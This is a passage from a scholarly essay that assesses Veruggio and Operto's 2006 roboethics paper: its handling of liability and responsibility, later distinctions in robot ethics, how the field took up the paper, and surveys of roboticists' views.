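Marino and Tamburrini deny that there is a gap. They accept that a lack of control can rule out moral blame, but point out that legal liability doesn't always require control. Parents can be liable for damage their children do, and producers for damage their goods do, even when no clear causal chain leads back to them. One old principle is that whoever takes the profit should bear the cost. Society can therefore decide in advance which damage it will tolerate and who will pay compensation.

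This settles who pays, but the family of the hundredth patient may also want to know who did wrong. That question can often be answered too, because a company that can't control everything its robot does still decides whether to sell it. Marino and Tamburrini mostly support the focus on people, since they treat a robot's unpredictability as a reason for better rules about human liability.

Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend the argument from what machines do to what they tell people. They argue that asserting something is an action, so a machine that can't be responsible for its actions can't be responsible for its assertions either. If a care robot tells a patient that two medicines are safe together, a human has to be responsible for that statement.

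### Veruggio's later distinctions

In 2010 Veruggio proposed writing a robot's "intelligence*" with a star, partly in reply to people who attribute minds to robots. He blamed much of the "mess" about robots' consciousness, emotions and rights on using the same words for robots and humans. He compared the star to notation in mathematics, where a hat over x marks an estimate and a tilde marks a measurement.

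Sullins could use the star to say that his robot nurse has responsibility* and leave open whether that is enough for responsibility. But the star can't settle that question, and anyone who thinks it does has assumed the conclusion. Veruggio's example of the four-legged thing is also slightly off, since taking it for a dog is a mistake even if "legs" means exactly the same in both cases.

Informed consent also poses a practical difficulty. Berzuk (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, examines robots that smile or hesitate as people do. These can trigger social instincts that make people respond as if to another human, and Berzuk asks whether users can be informed well enough to consent to this. A patient may know that a robot has only affection* and still become attached to it.

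In the same 2010 interview, Veruggio divided the field into two schools, "Robot-Ethics" for the study of technical safety procedures for robots and "roboethics" for the broader human ethics. The division is awkward because some of the Roadmap's best recommendations (black boxes, software keys and limits on autonomy) are technical safety procedures, which puts them under "Robot-Ethics".

An essay that Veruggio wrote with the philosopher Keith Abney in 2012 has a better scheme, with three meanings of "robot ethics":

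- the applied ethics of what robots do to society, including human dignity, the rights of the weakest and a possible "robotics divide"
- the moral code that programmers put into a robot, which the robot follows without being aware of it
- the ability of a robot to reason about ethics self-consciously and choose freely, which would make the robot itself responsible

Distinguishing robots that follow a programmed code from robots that choose for themselves repairs the main fault in the 2006 argument. Only the second kind requires consciousness, so only that kind is premature. Veruggio and Abney hold that any robot with some autonomy will in effect have a programmed code. Asaro had also included how people should treat robots, but Veruggio and Abney don't give this a separate place.

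### The ten-year limit, twenty years on

Veruggio and Operto were right that the decade ending in 2016 would not bring conscious robots. In their 2011 survey, *Bringing Ethics into the Design and Use of Robots*, the roboticists Łichocki, Kahn and Billard similarly left out sentient machines and robot rights, and discussed who is responsible when robots do harm.

But in 2016, ten years after the paper, the European Parliament considered making robots legal persons for civil liability, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. Companies are legal persons without being conscious, so the idea didn't depend on robots having minds. Veruggio and Operto had listed responsibility for harm among the problems to consider, but they kept it separate from robots' rights, which they connected with dignity and slavery.

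The questions about people are still current. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers ask whether the manufacturer, the hospital, the therapist or the programmer would be liable if a robot malfunctioned and hurt a child. They want caregivers to remain responsible for decisions about patients' health. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) presents its findings from talks with communities about wellbeing robots as four open questions for designers, because the problems have no straightforward solutions. Veruggio and Operto had said much the same about the Roadmap.

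The serial numbers are also now in use in China, where a standards committee introduced a 29-character identity code for every humanoid robot in June 2026. The code stays with the robot from production to recycling. Zhou (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, reports that more than 28,000 robots already had one. China had tens of thousands of humanoids in operation by then, according to Trock (2026), in *China Has So Many Humanoid Robots*. The committee's chairman gave almost the same reason as the Roadmap, that without reliable data it is hard to tell after an accident whether the user made a mistake or the product was defective. Under the standard, a repairer who replaces a key part must also link the code again and retest the robot. The committee probably didn't need the Roadmap to think of this, since cars have long had such numbers, but Veruggio had identified a real need.

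The decision to leave out the robot's own conduct looks worse. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles, includes a layer on how humanoids should treat humans. They should avoid psychological as well as physical harm, for example, and not take so much initiative that they undermine people's autonomy. Engineers have to carry out these principles, but the principles describe good behaviour for a robot.

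Even machine consciousness has become a subject of ordinary research. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveys what AI researchers and the public believe about it, and cites work on rights for humanoid robots and on moral consideration for AI systems by 2030. These beliefs are not evidence that any machine is conscious. But Veruggio and Operto meant their document to change with events, and a ten-year horizon starting in 2026 would have to include how to tell whether a robot can be wronged.

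## How the paper was received and used

Later writers took up the word "roboethics" and the Roadmap more readily than the article's reasoning. Because Veruggio was behind all three, readers can easily mistake the success of one for that of another.

### The word, the Roadmap and the article

The word "roboethics" caught on more than anything else in the paper. In Veruggio and Operto's 2010 interview, Veruggio recalled that it had not been in any encyclopedia or on Google before the Sanremo symposium. The Institut de Robòtica i Informàtica Industrial, a robotics institute in Barcelona, now has a "Roboethics" section on its website and credits him with coining the term. Spyros Tzafestas made it the title of a 2016 textbook and, like Veruggio and Operto, called the field a branch of applied ethics.

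Not everyone kept the term "roboethics". The IEEE committee that grew out of Sanremo began as a committee on roboethics, but the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, on its page *Robot Ethics*, now calls it the Technical Committee for Robot Ethics. The society still places the field roughly where applied ethics and robotics meet. The paper's sense of "bottom-up" caught on less. Tzafestas has a section on bottom-up roboethics, but he means robots that learn how to behave, the sense that Wallach and Allen had made familiar in machine ethics.

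Rafael Capurro surveyed roboethics for a 2009 workshop at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. In *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011), he credits the term to Veruggio alone and cites a 2006 work under Veruggio's name only. His entry for Veruggio and Operto's joint article gives only its abstract, in a list of everything in the issue where it appeared.

Capurro writes that human-robot interaction already raises questions that are "theoretically less ambitious but practically more important" than the creation of moral machines. He means only machines that would be "more than machines with an ethical code", which leaves room for ordinary robots with a programmed code among the practical questions. Veruggio and Operto, who made a similar argument from urgency, had put off the whole subject, including programmed codes. Capurro also warns that people sometimes confuse thinking ethically about robots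 with trying to make robots think ethically.

Capurro mainly adds what he calls intercultural roboethics, a close analysis of how people in different cultures perceive robots, which could later support a comparative ethics. Veruggio and Operto had asked for something like this when they contrasted European and Japanese machines in two sentences. Capurro's interest is only weak evidence of the article's reach because he had helped to publish it and later worked with Veruggio on case studies.

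Fleres, Veling and colleagues (2023), in *Integrative Robo-Ethics*, make the largest claim for Veruggio's influence. They trace the field to the Sanremo symposium and the Roadmap, and describe all later work on the ethics and regulation of robotics as "transformative re-elaborations" of his approach. They count among this work Robolaw, a European project that published guidelines for regulators in 2014, and Mady Delvaux's 2016 draft report to the European Parliament on robots.

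Some of this is plausible. The Robolaw guidelines recommend different legal solutions for different applications, much as the Roadmap treats each kind of robot separately. Delvaux wrote that Asimov's laws must for now apply to designers, producers and operators, since nobody can turn them into machine code. She also proposed a code of conduct for engineers and licences for designers and users. But her most controversial proposal, to give robots legal personhood as "electronic persons", is close to the opposite of an ethics for the people who make and use robots.

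Not all later work depended on the Roadmap. Research in machine ethics continued from an article on artificial moral agents that Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published in 2000, before Veruggio coined the word "roboethics".

Citation counts wouldn't settle how much the article itself mattered, because writers can cite nearly the same text from the 2006 article, the Roadmap, Veruggio's conference paper or a later reprint. The CNR's catalogue entry for the article also has no figure from Scopus, one of the main citation databases. A citation doesn't show that the writer used the argument, either. Some writers cite the article for a definition of roboethics that includes how people should treat robots, a question Veruggio and Operto deliberately left out.

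Wallach and Asaro (2017) reprinted the article in *Machine ethics and robot ethics*, a collection of earlier papers. They placed it at the start of the part on robot ethics, after papers such as Roger Clarke's on Asimov's laws and Nick Bostrom's on advanced artificial intelligence. Neither editor shared its approach. Wallach had spent years working on how to make machines moral, and Asaro had argued in the same 2006 issue for a single framework covering people and robots. They presumably chose the article because it was an early statement of the field, so its inclusion doesn't show that it had persuaded them.

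### From four opinions to four kinds of robot

The article's four views of what a robot is were later used in an odd way. Veruggio and Operto had reported them as different people's opinions about robots in general: that robots are mere machines, have an ethical dimension, are moral agents or will become a new species.

Steinert (2014), in *The Five Robots*, instead sorted the topics in debates about the ethics of robots. He found four clusters, which he called "gravitational centers", and added a "meta-perspective" in which ethicists and roboticists consider how their own disciplines influence their thinking. He wanted to help roboticists find their way through the debate and to give them common ground with professional ethicists.

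Steinert's scheme has two advantages over the 2006 list. It separates robots that act from robots that others act upon, which Veruggio and Operto had combined in their summary of Floridi. It also drops the category of robots as a new species and adds the effects of robots on society and its norms. A single care robot can belong to all of Steinert's topics, since it is a tool for the nursing home, residents may kick it, it makes some decisions on its own, and it may change what people think they owe their elderly parents.

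In *Where Are We At?*, Callari, Oostveen and colleagues (2023) used four "typologies" to sort research on human-robot collaboration. They credit these jointly to Steinert and to the 2017 reprint of Veruggio and Operto's article, although the two lists differ.

| Opinions about all robots (2006) | Topics of debate (2014) | Kinds of robot (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but machines | Means to a goal | Factory robots and many military robots |
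| Have an ethical dimension | Recipients of ethical behaviour | Care robots, companion robots and robot pets |
| Moral agents | Moral agents | Autopilots, autonomous weapons and self-driving cars |
| A new species | Factors with an ethical impact | Superintelligent robots, robots with living tissue and cyborgs |

Callari and colleagues wrote a narrative review, which organises a body of research without trying to count or weigh every study. They searched eight databases, including Scopus and Google Scholar, for works that combined ethics, roboethics or moral agency with terms for collaborative, social, assistive or military robots. They screened the results by abstract and coded the selected works together, using the four robot types as preset categories. They don't say how many works they included, so readers can't tell how many papers raised a given concern.

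Their findings are useful all the same:

- **Machines.** Debate about factories centres on lost jobs, while the particular questions that workers face on the shop floor remain little explored. One is whether everyone must take on creative work to stay employed, including people who are comfortable with routine. Others are anxiety and burnout, and what managers may do with data on a worker's performance. In military use, soldiers may trust robots too much, and a country that expects fewer casualties of its own may go to war more easily.
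- **Ethical dimensions.** Studies of care and companion robots report less agitation and loneliness among patients. Critics worry about surveillance at home and about treating old people as objects to be handled. Some people with dementia took robot pets for real animals and became attached to them, so caregivers should say clearly that the pet is a robot.
- **Moral agents.** Researchers disagree about whether trolley dilemmas, in which someone must choose who dies in an accident, capture the real problem for self-driving cars. The main worry is who has to answer for a machine's decisions.
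- **A new species.** Callari and colleagues connect this type with science fiction, but also put here the questions of whether it is acceptable to kick a robot and whether robots should have rights.

The four categories don't fit the material well. Callari and colleagues discuss lethal autonomous weapons as mere machines and then list them again as moral agents. In practice, they sorted most of the literature by where robots work, in the factory and the army, in care, or on the road. Because they fixed the categories in advance, they had little chance to discover the poor fit.

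The original opinions also changed in later work. The view that robots are nothing but machines applies to a robot dog as well as a welding arm. Floridi argued that a moral agent need not have free will or responsibility, but Callari and colleagues, following Steinert and Sullins, want designers to build in autonomy, sensitivity to values, and responsibility. The fourth view changed most. Storrs Hall predicted machines that would be morally better than people, but the review presents his new species as the robots of early films that enslave humanity, "luckily" still fictional.

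Veruggio and Operto are partly to blame when readers mistake their list of four views for a classification. They put the views under the heading "What is a Robot?" and gave each one a short label, but didn't compare them or say which questions they answered, so a hurried reader could easily make this mistake.

### The handbook chapters

Veruggio and Operto continued the work with a chapter on roboethics in the *Springer Handbook of Robotics*, a standard reference for engineers. Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, drew its readers' attention to the chapter. The handbook was perhaps a more valuable place for them to publish than an ethics journal, because roboticists would come across their work there.

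In the 2008 chapter, Veruggio and Operto still present roboethics as a new applied ethics, but they date the proposal to 2001 or 2002. The chapter is 24 pages long, while the 2006 article is seven. They use some of the extra space to explain basic concepts of ethics in science and technology, on the grounds that engineers know some of the issues well and scholars of the humanities know others. They also repair the article's worst omission by presenting the Roadmap's taxonomy in detail, with the most urgent problems in each main field of robotics. They leave a deeper treatment to "further studies".

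In 2011 Veruggio edited an issue of the IEEE's robotics magazine on roboethics with Jorge Solis and Machiel Van der Loos, and Operto contributed an article. For the handbook's second edition, published in 2016, Veruggio and Operto revised their chapter with George Bekey, an American roboticist who had co-edited a collection called *Robot Ethics*. The new version covers the nine years since the worldwide debate began. If they were counting from Sanremo, they wrote it around 2013, before the European Parliament took up the idea of electronic persons.

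The new chapter is only two pages longer than the old one. It still presents roboethics as an applied ethics and keeps the Roadmap's taxonomy. Veruggio and Operto had promised an "Open Work" that events would reshape, and the new chapter does add material, but it seems to update the catalogue more than the argument. By then, changes to the argument were appearing elsewhere, as in Veruggio and Abney's 2012 essay.

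### Robots as instruments and robots as they appear

Some philosophers think that an ethics for designers and users starts from a mistaken picture of technology. In *The Machine Question* (2012) and *Robot Rights* (2018), David Gunkel criticises what he calls the instrumental theory, which holds that robots are tools with no moral standing of their own, so only what people do with them matters morally. Gunkel replies that the theory assumes robots have no moral standing, when ethics ought to examine whether they do. People once excluded other human beings and animals from moral concern with the same confidence, and machines that learn or keep people company are no longer easy to classify as tools.

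This criticism of Veruggio and Operto is partly right. They didn't claim that robots are only tools, and their focus on humans applied only to the "first release" of the Roadmap. But a reader who follows their advice will treat robots exactly as the instrumental theory recommends, and they didn't indicate what would make them change their approach.

The instrumental theory also has thoughtful defenders, including the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argued in 2010 that people should build robots as servants and avoid giving them any moral claims. On her view, designers decide what a robot is like, so they can avoid making one that anybody owes anything to. This would have been a stronger basis for Veruggio and Operto's focus than the claim that the subject was premature, because it would still apply after the ten years were over.

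In "Personal Robots, Appearance, and Human Good" (2009), Mark Coeckelbergh criticised a common approach in roboethics that focuses on what goes on in a robot's mind and which moral rules apply to the robot. He proposed studying how robots appear to the people who live with them, how the interaction affects those people as social and emotional beings, and whether it contributes to a good human life. He wanted philosophers to start from experience and to imagine ways of living with robots.

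In 2009, Coeckelbergh described a turn "from robots to humans", so he agreed with Veruggio and Operto that the ethics should be for humans. But he would have found their article lacking an account of the relationship between humans and robots. It lists "cognitive and affective bonds toward machines" among the problems of industrial society without discussing them further.

The patients who mistook robot pets for real animals show why this matters. Nobody in the debate thinks the pets are alive. But even if a nursing home records a pet's every movement, gives it a serial number and knows exactly who is liable for it, the staff must still decide whether it is right to let a confused woman love it. Telling her the truth each morning may be honest but cruel. Coeckelbergh's approach doesn't answer the question either, but it at least starts by considering her.

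### Roboticists fifteen years later

Veruggio and Operto wanted ethical work on robots to start before accidents forced it. Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, has since given a new reason to think this is possible. Ethical work usually lags far behind a technology, and it lagged badly with artificial intelligence, but social robots by their nature reach people more slowly. That gives roboticists and other scholars more time to think, although the spread of humanoids in China suggests that the extra time may be running out.

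Roboticists may not want to spend time with philosophers. Between 2017 and 2019, a philosopher working with Fleres and colleagues spent three months in a British robotics laboratory and more than three in a French one, and visited two in Italy for a day each. He gave a seminar on Delvaux's draft report at each laboratory and then handed out a questionnaire. The 57 people who answered ranged from master's students to professors, and three quarters considered themselves robotics researchers.

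Only about a third of respondents said they had faced an ethical dilemma in developing robots. Most (62%) said several parties share liability for what a robot does, while 15% thought the responsibility was more theirs than anyone else's. Respondents were divided on whether social robots could pose a real risk to humans, with 47% saying yes and 39% saying no. An overwhelming majority opposed electronic personhood, though few explained why.

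The sample is small, and the philosopher had pointed out weaknesses in the draft report just before asking participants about it, so their opposition to electronic persons may partly reflect his own opinion. This is less of a problem for the question about dilemmas, which concerned the participants' own work. The answer to that question poses a difficulty for a bottom-up ethics, because people who have never noticed an ethical problem in their work have few cases to contribute.

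Fleres and colleagues also found that the roboticists they surveyed cared about the ethical implications of robotics and supported policies to address them, but had little understanding of, or trust in, what experts from other fields could do to regulate robotics. Veruggio and Operto had argued that roboticists need other disciplines because they don't fully understand the words they themselves use, whereas the survey participants seemed more worried that people in those disciplines don't understand robots.

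Fleres and colleagues complain that many ethicists are ignored because they condemn all social robots, and that others apply frameworks from bioethics to new problems. The second complaint could also be made about the Roadmap's borrowed principles. They propose placing philosophers in laboratories long enough to learn how people there work, which would take more than the week spent in Genoa.
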